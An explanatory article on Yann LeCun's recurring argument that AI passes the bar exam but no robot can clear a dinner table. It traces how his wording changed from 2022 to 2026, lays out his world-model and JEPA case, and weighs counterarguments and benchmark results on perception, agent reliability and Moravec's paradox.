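# Yann LeCun's argument that AI passes the bar exam but no robot can clear a dinner table

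## What LeCun said, when, and in answer to whom

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for research on deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's AI (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). He used to lead AI research at Meta and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. Since 2023 he has given the same answer to claims that AI is close to human-level intelligence. He says AI systems pass the bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, yet no robot can clear a dinner table as a ten-year-old can, and no car learns to drive in 20 hours as a teenager does. He is criticizing large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text.

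LeCun gave the fullest version of the contrast in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024. He had just compared the amount of data a small child takes in with the amount in an LLM's training text. About nine minutes in, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he turned to what he called "the old Moravec paradox". He said LLMs can pass the bar exam, "so they must be smart", but they can't learn to drive in 20 hours like any 17-year-old. They also can't learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, which any ten-year-old learns "in one shot". He finished by asking what kind of learning or reasoning architecture we are missing that keeps us from having "level five" cars and domestic robots.

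"Level five" comes from the scale engineers use to grade driving automation. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions that a human driver could manage. A Level 4 car also drives without a human, but only in set areas or conditions. A driverless taxi that works only in one city is therefore not a counterexample to LeCun's remark about Level 5.

Moravec's paradox dates from the 1980s and is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tasks that people find hard are often easy for computers, while perception and movement, which people hardly notice themselves doing, are hard for computers. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. On the podcast, LeCun's examples were chess and integrals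 for what computers do easily, and driving a car or grabbing an object for what they do poorly. The bar exam is a later example of the first kind. Moravec attributed the pattern to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to work on seeing and moving but very little time to work on abstract reasoning. LeCun sees it as a sign that AI lacks something researchers have yet to invent.

### The teenager came first

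LeCun made the 20-hour comparison before ChatGPT was released. In an earlier interview with Fridman, in January 2022, he asked how most teenagers learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice when a self-driving car can't learn to do it properly even with millions of hours in simulation. The full conversation is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. He was criticizing two ways of training a machine, not LLMs. Supervised learning, which works from examples that people have labelled, needs a great many of them, and reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, needs what he called a "ridiculously large" number of trials. He said this is why we don't have self-driving cars.

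LeCun wanted more self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data. He called it "our best shot at the moment" and pointed to its enormous success with text. LLMs learn by predicting missing text, so he first used the example of the teenager to argue for the family of methods that produced them, and later to argue against them. This was only a partial reversal, because he had hoped for a machine that would learn how the world works from video, and he said at the time that nobody had really succeeded in building one.

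People reply to LeCun that a 17-year-old brings years of background knowledge to the first driving lesson. He told Fridman that they are right, but he wants to know how babies acquire that knowledge. He published the driving question that June in his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, again using the example of an adolescent who learns to drive in about 20 hours.

### The bar exam and the dishwasher, 2023

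OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and reported that it had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, the version of the test that most US states use. The company put that score at around the 90th percentile of test takers, compared with around the 10th for the previous model, GPT-3.5. The 90th percentile figure was widely repeated and was useful to anyone arguing that AI was nearly human.

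Eric Martínez later lowered GPT-4's percentile considerably in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). He objected mainly to the comparison group. The 90th percentile was roughly right for people who sit the exam in February, many of whom failed it the previous July and score well below the average candidate. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 fell below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that it ranked in the 62nd percentile among first-time takers (42nd on the essays) and the 48th among those who passed (15th on the essays).

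All of this is out of date, because later models are far stronger than GPT-4. It also does little to weaken LeCun's contrast, which depends only on AI passing the bar exam, since a candidate who scores in the middle of those who pass becomes a lawyer like the rest.

By April 2023, LeCun was using the table and dishwasher examples in a thread addressed to Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2022 he had been telling fellow engineers, in effect, that their methods were wasteful. Now he was answering people who worried about superhuman AI, and he offered the examples as a reason to worry less.

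By June 2023, LeCun was using the exam and the dishes in the same comparison. At Viva Tech, a technology conference in Paris, he said an AI system could now pass the bar but couldn't load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could "learn in 10 minutes". He blamed the training data, saying the systems had learned purely from text and most human knowledge "has nothing to do with language". CNBC covered the remarks in *Artificial intelligence is not yet as smart as a dog* (2023). Business Insider repeated the comparison, but neither account includes the teenager.

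The setting in June was much like April's. Citi Newsroom ran the Viva Tech remarks alongside comments LeCun had made to BBC News, in which he dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as "a projection of human nature on machines". He did not deny that computers would one day be more intelligent than people, but he thought that was years, if not decades, away.

### March 2024: Fridman, Musk and Harvard

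LeCun had combined all three parts of the argument by March 2024, in the second Fridman interview described above. He posts a great deal, so he may well have done so earlier.

He used the contrast at least twice more that month. One of those times he was answering Elon Musk, who had posted that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. LeCun replied "No," according to Business Today's *Godfather of AI shuts down Elon Musk* (2024). If Musk were right, he said, "we would have AI systems that could teach themselves to drive" in 20 hours, like any 17-year-old. He left out the bar exam and led with driving, a pointed choice in a reply to the head of the carmaker Tesla.

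On 28 March he lectured at Harvard's mathematics department, and he makes the comparison twice in his slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). On one slide a ten-year-old learns to clear the table "in one shot"; on another the child learns to clear it and fill the dishwasher "in minutes". Both slides include the 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours, and on the second he lists "unlimited Level-5 autonomous driving" as missing. He also writes that a house cat can plan complex actions, and summarises Moravec's paradox as the idea that what is easy for humans is difficult for AI, and vice versa.

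In the same 2024 slides, LeCun listed writing assistance and help with code among LLMs' strengths, and "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things they were not good for. Elsewhere in the deck, he demonstrated Meta's image generator with a joke prompt for a picture of a Harvard mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis at a blackboard with the help of an intelligent robot.

In October 2024, LeCun told more than a thousand people at Columbia University that LLMs pass complex exams like the bar but still can't do simple practical things that a child could. Currin (2024), in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, also records his answer to anyone who might point to driverless cars. He said existing autonomous vehicles rely on approaches that "cheat".

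### 2026: the Olympiad, then Riemann

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, someone asked LeCun whether superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at everything, would arrive soon. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just suggested that early versions might be a few years away. LeCun repeated his contrast, this time with a longer list of tests. He said that systems now "pass the bar exam and win mathematical Olympiads", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026), but that we still have no domestic robots. He also added a new complaint that, in his view, nobody had trained a system to drive by imitation alone, even though millions of hours of recorded human driving should be enough to do it.

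The next big occasion after LeCun's July exchange with the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and had been open for 167 years. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the model at first, and that then "Claude began to leave me in awe" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* dates Musk's post about entering the singularity, the point at which AI progress would speed up beyond anyone's control, to two days after the announcement. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote the same day that superintelligence was arriving soon.

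LeCun's reply to Musk was sarcastic. In a report on the exchange dated 23 November, the Telugu daily Andhrajyothy (2026) says LeCun remarked that he had learned that day that we have superintelligence but still don't have Level 5 cars. He added that this superintelligence could not do what a 17-year-old learns in 20 hours, that today's robots come nowhere near what an eight-year-old does with no training, and that it was kinder not to mention cats. *La superintelligence est en train d'arriver* (Imperatrice, 2026) gives his verdict in French as "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence) and contrasts it with both Wang's and Musk's enthusiasm.

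As background to the choice of Level 5, Andhrajyothy points out that Musk was once confident Teslas would reach it in 2021. The newspaper puts Tesla's newest vehicle, the Cybercab, at Level 4, and says Musk has lately taken the view that cars don't need Level 5. It also reads the remark about eight-year-olds as a dig at Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot.

### How the wording moved

| Date and occasion | What AI can do | The household task | Driving | Source |
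|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022, Fridman interview | – | – | Most teenagers, about 20 hours | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| June 2023, Viva Tech | Bar exam | Load a dishwasher; age 10, in 10 minutes | – | Business Insider |
| March 2024, Fridman interview | Bar exam | Clear table, fill dishwasher; age 10, in one shot | Age 17, 20 hours; Level 5 | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| March 2024, reply to Musk | – | – | Age 17, 20 hours | Business Today |
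| March 2024, Harvard | – | Clear table, fill dishwasher; age 10, in minutes | Age 17, 20 hours; Level 5 | LeCun |
| October 2024, Columbia | Bar exam | Simple tasks a child could do | Age 17, 20 hours; Level 5 | Currin |
| February 2026, India AI Impact Summit | Bar exam, mathematical Olympiads | Domestic robots | Age 17, 20 hours | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |
| November 2026, reply to Musk | Riemann hypothesis (Musk's evidence) | What an untrained child of 8 does | Age 17, 20 hours; Level 5 | Andhrajyothy |

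The column on what AI can do has changed the most. In March 2024, LeCun listed mathematics among the weaknesses of LLMs. Less than two years later he was citing Olympiad wins as common knowledge, and by November 2026 he was responding to a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics. His conclusion did not change. Critics can fairly ask what an AI would have to do at a desk before he gave it any weight. He can reply that he hasn't moved the goalposts, because he still uses the 20-hour figure he cited in 2022.

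The child in LeCun's comparison varies more. The child is usually ten years old, once eight, and sometimes replaced by a cat. In the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, LeCun contrasts AI that passes the bar exam with robots that can't do what a cat can do. The choice seems to matter little, since any creature that handles the physical world without effort would serve his argument.

LeCun tends to conflate two claims about machines. The first is that no machine learns to drive in 20 hours or to clear a table in ten minutes. The second is that no machine can drive at Level 5 or clear the table at all, however long it trained. The published text of his Indian remarks says that we don't have self-driving cars, then begins a new sentence with "They can teach themselves to drive in 20 hours". He almost certainly meant that we have no cars *that* can teach themselves in 20 hours. A robotaxi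 would refute the printed claim that we have no self-driving cars, but not the claim he probably intended, because its training took vastly more than 20 hours of driving.

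## LeCun's case: what the contrast is meant to show

LeCun uses the contrast to open an argument that LLMs, however large, will not reach human-level intelligence. He rarely sets the argument out in order. Pieced together from his lectures and interviews, and in its strongest form, it runs like this:

1. Observation: young people learn physical tasks with little or no practice. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours. A ten-year-old clears the table at the first request, which researchers call doing a task zero-shot.
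2. Observation: machines don't learn this way, even with far more data. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), the best driving systems of the time needed millions or billions of labelled pieces of data, plus millions of simulated trials.
3. Inference: people have something that machines lack.
4. Inference: that something is a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, and people use it to plan.
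5. Inference: training on text cannot supply such a model.
6. Conclusion: more text and bigger LLMs will not produce human-level intelligence.

The bar exam example is meant to rule out the easy explanation that machines can't do the dishes because they aren't clever enough yet. If a system can pass the exam but can't clear a table, it probably lacks something other than what exams measure.

A reader can accept the two observations and still reject the steps that follow. Step 3 is fairly safe, since a large difference in learning speed must have some cause, but the cause could be years of experience, an inherited brain or better hands. Steps 4 and 5 are LeCun's own theory. In a January 2026 talk at AI House Davos, he said a ten-year-old can clear the table the first time "because of a world model", which is a hypothesis about children that the dinner-table example doesn't test.

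In *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training, and he denies that it is just a collection of skills. By that definition, a robot that had rehearsed clearing tables for a year would have only a skill. His criterion is sample efficiency, meaning how little practice a learner needs.

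### Planning with a world model

A world model in LeCun's sense takes the state of the world at one moment and a possible action, and predicts the state that would follow. A machine with such a model can predict the results of actions without performing them, then choose the sequence that should end closest to its goal. Engineers call this model predictive control, and LeCun told Fridman that they have used it to plan rocket trajectories since the early 1960s. He wants a machine to learn its world model from observation.

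LeCun says an LLM-based agent chooses its next action directly from the situation, without imagining the result. He allows some exceptions. He told James Manyika of Google that some systems now generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, which he called "a very primitive form" of search (LeCun and Manyika).

Long tasks need plans at several levels. LeCun's usual example is a trip from his New York office to Paris. The traveller first decides to go to the airport, then to find a taxi, then to stand up from the chair. Nobody plans the whole trip as a series of muscle movements. Clearing a table has the same structure on a smaller scale. LeCun admitted to Fridman that "nobody really knows how to do this in AI" (Lex Fridman Podcast), including the people working on his own approach.

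### The teenager's other 17 years

The most common objection to the driving example is that a teenager learning to drive already has years of experience. LeCun estimates that a child has been awake for 16,000 hours by the age of four. At that rate, a 17-year-old has been awake for about 68,000 hours, or about 99,000 assuming 16 waking hours a day. Twenty hours of driving practice is therefore 0.02% to 0.03% of the learner's waking life.

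LeCun conceded this in January 2022 and built his argument on it, using the example of someone driving beside a cliff. The driver knows that turning the wheel to the right will send the car over the edge and that this would be bad. A system that learns purely by trial and error, with no model of the world, has to go over the cliff thousands of times to learn that this is a bad idea, thousands more to learn how to avoid it, and then millions more to avoid it in every situation (Lex Fridman Podcast).

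That is a good answer to the objection about experience, but it changes what the example shows. On this account, the teenager learned most of what driving requires before the first lesson, largely by watching, so the example no longer shows someone learning to drive from almost nothing.

The answer doesn't cover evolution. A baby is born with a visual system and drives that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, which a count of waking hours leaves out. LeCun accepts part of this. He told Manyika that human intelligence is specialized and is "what evolution found was useful for our species to survive", and his proposed design includes a built-in module that computes "discomfort". But he thinks babies learn basic physics by observation. His evidence is that most six-month-olds haven't worked out that unsupported objects fall, while ten-month-olds have. He says eight-month-olds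 in highchairs are running the experiment when they repeatedly throw their toys on the floor.

The ages show that infants' expectations change, but not how much of the change comes from learning and how much from the brain maturing, or how much inherited structure the learning depends on. At Davos LeCun also cited octopuses, which become highly intelligent within months without ever meeting their parents, to show that an animal can do without a teacher. But an octopus has also had very little time to observe the world, so it is at least as good an example of inheritance. If evolution provides much of a child's ability, that may partly explain why a machine needs far more data than a child.

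### How much data a child sees

LeCun supports step 5 with a calculation. In his March 2024 version, an LLM trains on about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) at two bytes each, or 2×10¹³ bytes of text. A person would need 170,000 years to read that much at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, each carrying 10 bytes per second, for a total of 20 megabytes per second. Over four years, the child therefore receives 1.15×10¹⁵ bytes, about 58 times as much data as the LLM. LeCun rounded this to 50 and added that a child takes in more data than the LLM within 300 hours.

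The ratio depends heavily on the assumed data rate of the optic nerves. The blog post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* compares that rate with an estimate of about 2 megabytes a second for both eyes, taken from a question-and-answer site. Using the lower estimate cuts the ratio to about 6. The post adds that the real information content is probably orders of magnitude lower still.

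LeCun has since made the same cut himself. His September 2025 slides for a seminar at New York University, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), use a lower rate of one byte a second per fibre and a higher estimate for text. He used the same numbers at Brown in April 2026.

| | March 2024 | September 2025 and April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 1×10¹³ | 3×10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
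| LLM's text, in bytes | 2×10¹³ | 9×10¹³ |
| Bytes per second per nerve fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Child's visual data by age four, in bytes | 1.15×10¹⁵ | 1.15×10¹⁴ |
| Child's data compared with the LLM's | about 58 times | about 1.3 times |

In both later sets of slides, LeCun still concludes that the child has seen more data. But in July 2026 he told an audience in Paris that a four-year-old has seen "as much training data as the biggest LLMs", according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

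In 2024 LeCun told Fridman that language is "low bandwidth" and that "there's just not enough information there". But if the two amounts are about equal, quantity can't explain why the child can clear a table and the LLM can't, so step 5 has to rest on what the data is about. His remark that blind children get the data through touch, reported in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, also suggests that the content matters. The remark is plausible, but it means the optic nerve was never essential to the argument.

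Fridman had raised a different objection in 2024, that text is already compressed, so a byte of it may hold much more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun agreed, but answered that compressed data is less redundant, and that systems which learn by prediction need redundancy because they discover structure through repeated patterns. He has a point, since a child sees thousands of objects fall. But redundant bytes add the least information, so with this answer LeCun gives up the byte count as a measure of knowledge. The answer is also hard to reconcile with his remark, in the same interview, that learning by prediction works "really well for text".

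LeCun's remaining claim is about what people write down. Fridman suggested that an LLM could work out gravity from enough jokes about dropped cups. LeCun replied that people don't communicate what everyone already knows, so most of what babies learn is absent from text. This is the best version of step 5, and the byte counts are not evidence for or against it.

### Why words work and video frames fail

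LeCun says he and his colleagues at Meta spent about ten years trying an obvious remedy, training a model on video the way LLMs train on text. He has an explanation for why it failed.

A system can't be sure of the missing word in "the cat is chasing the blank in the kitchen", but it can score every word in a dictionary of perhaps 100,000, turn the scores into probabilities and favour "mouse". Video has no such dictionary because the possible next frames form a vast continuous range, and LeCun says nobody knows how to represent probabilities over it usefully. If a camera pans across a room, a viewer can predict that there will be more wall, but not the painting on it or the texture of the carpet. A system that must make a single prediction tends to average the possibilities and produce a blurry image.

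LeCun's slogan that generative architectures "do not work" for images and video is about what a network learns from generating them. In his view, these architectures fill the gaps with plausible details without capturing how the scene works. Video generators can produce good-looking footage, but that doesn't settle whether he is right.

His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of what is missing instead of every pixel. In the video version, researchers hide parts of a clip. One network, the encoder E, turns the partly hidden clip x into a set of numbers called a representation. A second encoder, E′, does the same for the full clip y. A predictor P then estimates the second representation from the first, and training reduces the error on the hidden parts:

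error = |P(E(x)) − E′(y)|

Because the system never has to reconstruct the clip, it can discard whatever it can't predict. In LeCun's example of a windy road, the system should register that leaves are moving without tracking each leaf. But an encoder that gave the same output for every clip would make the error zero and learn nothing, a failure researchers call collapse. One way to prevent it is to make E′ a slow-moving average of E and never adjust E′ directly to reduce the error.

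LeCun says the video models now show a little common sense. When researchers show them a clip where a ball stops in mid-air or vanishes, their prediction error jumps.

### V-JEPA 2 on robot arms

The main test of the idea on real robots appeared in June 2025 in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a paper LeCun co-wrote while still at Meta. The team trained a JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with records of the arm's movements. The clips included failed attempts, and the team used no information about which task the arm was attempting or whether it succeeded.

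The team ran the finished system, V-JEPA 2-AC, on robot arms in two labs that had supplied no training data. They gave it a photograph of the desired result. At each step, it sampled possible movements, predicted the representation each would lead to, and refined its choice towards the movement whose predicted representation was closest to that of the photograph. The arm made that movement, and the system replanned from a new camera image. The comparison system, Octo, is a vision-language-action model, a pretrained robot controller that outputs movements directly. The success rates below are averages over the two labs, with ten trials of each task in each lab.

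| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These are small samples, and the arm oddly did better at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, although picking up a box includes grasping it.

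Assran and colleagues also tested LeCun's claim about pixels more directly, by planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. In one lab, Cosmos never picked up and placed an object successfully, while V-JEPA 2-AC did so in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. The two tied at 20% on grasping a box. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, even though it considered only a tenth as many options. This is good evidence that planning with representations takes less computation, but it is one comparison with one video model, and the team believed theirs was the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos.

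The system is still a long way from clearing a table. Picking up and placing an object took 18 steps, each with 16 seconds of planning, so the planning alone took nearly five minutes. The team also had to supply photographs of the intermediate stages, so people did the higher-level planning that LeCun considers essential. They tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Errors built up as the system predicted further ahead, which is awkward for LeCun because he has long argued that LLMs are "doomed" by errors that accumulate from one token to the next.

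The 62 hours of robot data are the most encouraging number for LeCun's argument. They are not far from the 20 hours a teenager takes to learn to drive, and they were enough for the system to work on unfamiliar arms, which supports the idea that background knowledge from watching makes a new skill quick to learn. The million hours of video are harder to reconcile with how children learn, because most four-year-olds can pick up a cup and have been awake for less than a sixtieth of that time.

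### What LeCun does not claim, and what he is building

LeCun objects to the route the industry has taken toward human-level AI. At Brown he said it had invested hundreds of billions on the assumption that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS" (Brown University (2026)). He still told Fridman that LLMs are "certainly useful" and could support a whole industry, and his slides at Brown state that "there is no question that machines will eventually surpass humans". He also told Fridman that an intelligent system needs grounding in some reality, but that the reality could be simulated, so the system wouldn't need a body. He called JEPA "a first step".

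LeCun has since founded a company based on the same thesis. He told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Smith (2025) reported that within a month he was in talks to raise money for Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs at a valuation of about $3.5 billion. The company later raised more than $1 billion. LeCun says that Zuckerberg supported the work on world models, but that Meta's AI organization shifted its focus in 2025 to catching up on LLMs. He also thought world models would be most useful in places such as power plants and drug factories, which are not Meta's customers.

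LeCun therefore has a large financial interest in steps 4 and 5 being right. He held both views well before he had the company, and in his slides from both Harvard in 2024 and Brown in 2026, he advised other researchers to abandon generative models.

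## The case that the contrast proves less than LeCun says

Even if LeCun is right that no robot can clear a dinner table the way a ten-year-old does, it isn't obvious what follows about AI in general. LeCun and Andrew Gordon Wilson argued about this on X on 4 July 2026, and most of the dispute is in their few posts.

Wilson wrote that current AI systems beat most people at most problems that a person can solve on paper. In response, LeCun cited cars, domestic robots and house cats. Wilson conceded the point about robots, but wrote that driverless cars are now generally safer than human drivers. LeCun then widened his claim to include all continuous, noisy data, such as camera images, and AI agents that can reliably carry out long tasks on their own.

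### Two meanings of "human-level"

"Human-level" can mean that a machine matches people at intellectual work or at everything they do. LeCun's contrast refutes only the broader claim. A lawyer with paralysed arms can't clear a table either, but that doesn't count against her legal ability.

How much the contrast proves therefore depends on which claim LeCun is answering. One household job that no machine can do is a fair counterexample to the claim that superintelligence has arrived. Wilson had claimed much less, and what a house cat can do has no bearing on whether AI or people are better at problems on paper.

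LeCun's best answer is that tasks done on paper are a poor test of intelligence. In his January 2022 interview, he said progress in chess and Go had shown that people are "really terrible" at such games (Lex Fridman Podcast). Top Go players used to think they were two or three stones short of perfect play, but he put the real gap at nine or ten. He also said people rarely use logical reasoning and aren't particularly good at it. Fridman objected that we judge each other by our ability to solve such problems, as in IQ tests. LeCun disagreed, citing his own weakness at chess. If he is right about people's reasoning, Wilson's systems have outperformed people at something people do poorly.

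That is a reasonable view of what "intelligence" should mean, but a correct proof or a working program is just as valuable however bad people are at producing one. Reasoning of this kind is also much of what lawyers, programmers and scientists do for a living.

LeCun could also object to the comparison with the lawyer, who understands the table and could tell someone else how to clear it. If an AI system misunderstands what is on the table, better hands won't help it clear it.

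### A good driver that learned slowly

The 20-hour comparison is about how fast a driver learns, while Wilson's reply was about how well the car drives. If he is right about safety, passengers have little reason to care how much practice the car needed.

Slow learning also matters less for software, because a company can copy what one system has learned, while every teenager has to learn to drive from scratch. If a system needs a million hours of practice and the company installs it in 50,000 cars, that comes to 20 hours per car.

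LeCun has never objected to getting results this way. In 2022 Fridman told him he admired how Tesla split driving into more than a hundred perception tasks and collected new data wherever its cars ran into trouble. LeCun replied that engineers with a deadline and lives at stake have to take shortcuts, and that there was "nothing wrong with that". He described his own work as much earlier-stage research than theirs and said he didn't mind if the field took five or ten years to accept it.

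LeCun's case is stronger for homes than for cars. Driving is one job with an enormous market, so a company can afford to spend years and billions on it. A home has hundreds of small jobs, and every kitchen is different. Nobody will collect a million hours of data on each job, so a robot that can't learn quickly may never do most of them. Wilson's reply about cars therefore doesn't apply to homes.

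LeCun also told Fridman that hand-built systems eventually lose to systems that learn. He said that in the mid-2000s, hand-engineered methods for recognizing objects in images beat the neural networks he favoured, before the networks overtook them. The two main causes he gave were bigger data sets and faster chips, which companies that build LLMs are also betting on.

### Continuous, noisy data

LeCun had already made the wider claim in 2022, so he did not invent it to get out of an argument. He told Fridman that anticipating other people on the road is in some ways "way more complicated than chess", because it is continuous and uncertain, and that it feels easy only because we evolved to do it.

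The wider claim is also easier to test, since researchers can show a model pictures without building a robot. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with it than with text and symbols.

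That supports LeCun, but the 73% is a share of the mistakes, and the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also built the test around questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so it concentrates on known weak spots.

Other tests suggest the same. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures by 24 models on questions that call for visual intuition. In 53% of them the model misread something visible in the picture, and in 41% it failed to infer something the picture only implied. Failures of abstract reasoning made up 5%. When five or more models failed the same question, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason, which suggests a shared weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer, also reports consistent weaknesses.

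The results in *TuringSpace* (2026) support LeCun's view that AI's trouble isn't only a lack of hands, as it would be for a lawyer with paralysed arms. The models worked on interactive puzzles in three-dimensional scenes, which they could manipulate through a computer screen. Trouble operating the screen caused only 7.4% of the leading models' failures. Misreading the picture caused 57.1%, and the most common mistake was misjudging depth. On tasks where the models could see the effects of their own actions, they often misread those effects too.

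The same results give less support to his view that the industry needs a different design. Both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are LLMs that also take in images. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153, and perception errors made up 39 of the 56 extra failures. Developers can therefore reduce perception errors without giving up LLMs, though nobody knows how far.

### Reliable agents

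AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such tasks take many steps, so this is some evidence against LeCun's argument that errors accumulate until an LLM goes astray. Agents can notice a failed test and fix the program, which keeps some errors from accumulating. But LeCun asked for reliable agents, and an agent that often succeeds may still be unreliable.

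Kelly and colleagues grouped their easy questions into families of four close variants and ran each several times. The five best models could solve every family when allowed four tries, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every variant every time.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar measure to agents, comparing the share of tasks a model solves at least once in four attempts with the share it solves all four times. On one version of the tasks, the gap was 9 to 11 percentage points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and 24 to 26 points for the next three. The inconsistency therefore looks more like a problem that shrinks as models improve than a fixed barrier. But on another version, all 13 models solved fewer tasks, and the five strongest also became less consistent.

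How much an AI's failure rate matters depends on the job. A robot that drops one plate in ten is not very useful, but a coding agent that fails as often still is, because a programmer can test its code and send it back.

For agents in the physical world, the evidence favours LeCun more clearly. *RoboQuest* (2026) gave leading models physical tasks that required them to uncover hidden information, for instance by opening compartments or making a test print with a stamp. The models failed most of the time, though they could reliably carry out the movements when given that information.

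| First thing to go wrong | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never found the evidence it needed | 43% | 43% | 46% |
| Had the evidence but decided wrongly | 23% | 31% | 25% |
| Failed to carry out the movement | 21% | 19% | 18% |
| Disturbed something else in the scene | 13% | 7% | 12% |

Some models spotted the object they were looking for but never picked it up. LeCun could reasonably call this a failure of planning, which he wants world models to make possible. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but also with the agents having had too little practice at searching.

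### Moravec's paradox as a forecast

LeCun presents his contrast as a case of Moravec's paradox. In his January 2026 essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that the paradox is "neither true nor useful". He points out that nobody has tested it. A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot the two ratings against each other.

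Narayanan thinks researchers see the paradox because of which tasks they look at. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses, but nobody finds them interesting. Few researchers work on the many tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. The remaining tasks are easy for one side and hard for the other, so the paradox appears to hold whether or not it is true across all tasks.

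Narayanan also doubts Moravec's evolutionary explanation, which was that abstract reasoning is a recent and fairly simple addition to the brain. He thinks reasoning may depend on everything animal brains learned before it, in which case there is no separate skill for a machine to master first. The reasoning programs Moravec admired in the 1970s worked only in narrow worlds with fixed rules.

Narayanan's warning about robots matters most for LeCun's argument. Robotics could change as suddenly as computer vision did, and he calls it "false comfort" to assume that it won't. People used to cite computer vision as proof of Moravec's paradox, until deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012. The main ideas already existed when Moravec published his book in 1988, but researchers lacked the computing power to use them.

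Narayanan also considers superhuman reasoning a myth, so he does not agree with those who expect superintelligence. He wrote that AI reasoning able to replace experts in open-ended fields such as scientific research was "still very much unsolved". The mathematical results of autumn 2026 have made much of that out of date, but they fit his suggestion that AI improves fastest where it can check its answers automatically, as it can with a formal proof but not with a legal argument.

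A reader defended the paradox in the comments by comparing a chess position, which fits in 32 bytes, with a flower, whose full physical state would not fit in exabytes (AI as Normal Technology). The comparison is loose, because nobody needs the full physical state of a flower to pick it. But it is close to LeCun's own reason for thinking the physical world is hard. That reason doesn't depend on which tasks researchers find interesting, so he can give up the paradox as a general law and still keep his explanation of why robots can't clear a dinner table.

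Erdil (2024) puts the paradox more modestly in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, saying that how hard a task is for people is at best weakly correlated with how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at outlining cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Erdil uses the paradox to estimate which jobs will be hard to automate.

The modest version weakens LeCun's case as well as supporting it. If human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty, we shouldn't infer from a bar exam that a robot can do the dishes, or from the dishes that AI is far from doing the rest of a lawyer's job, or a mathematician's. A robot's failure at a child's chore seems damning only if we expect machines to master easy tasks before hard ones.

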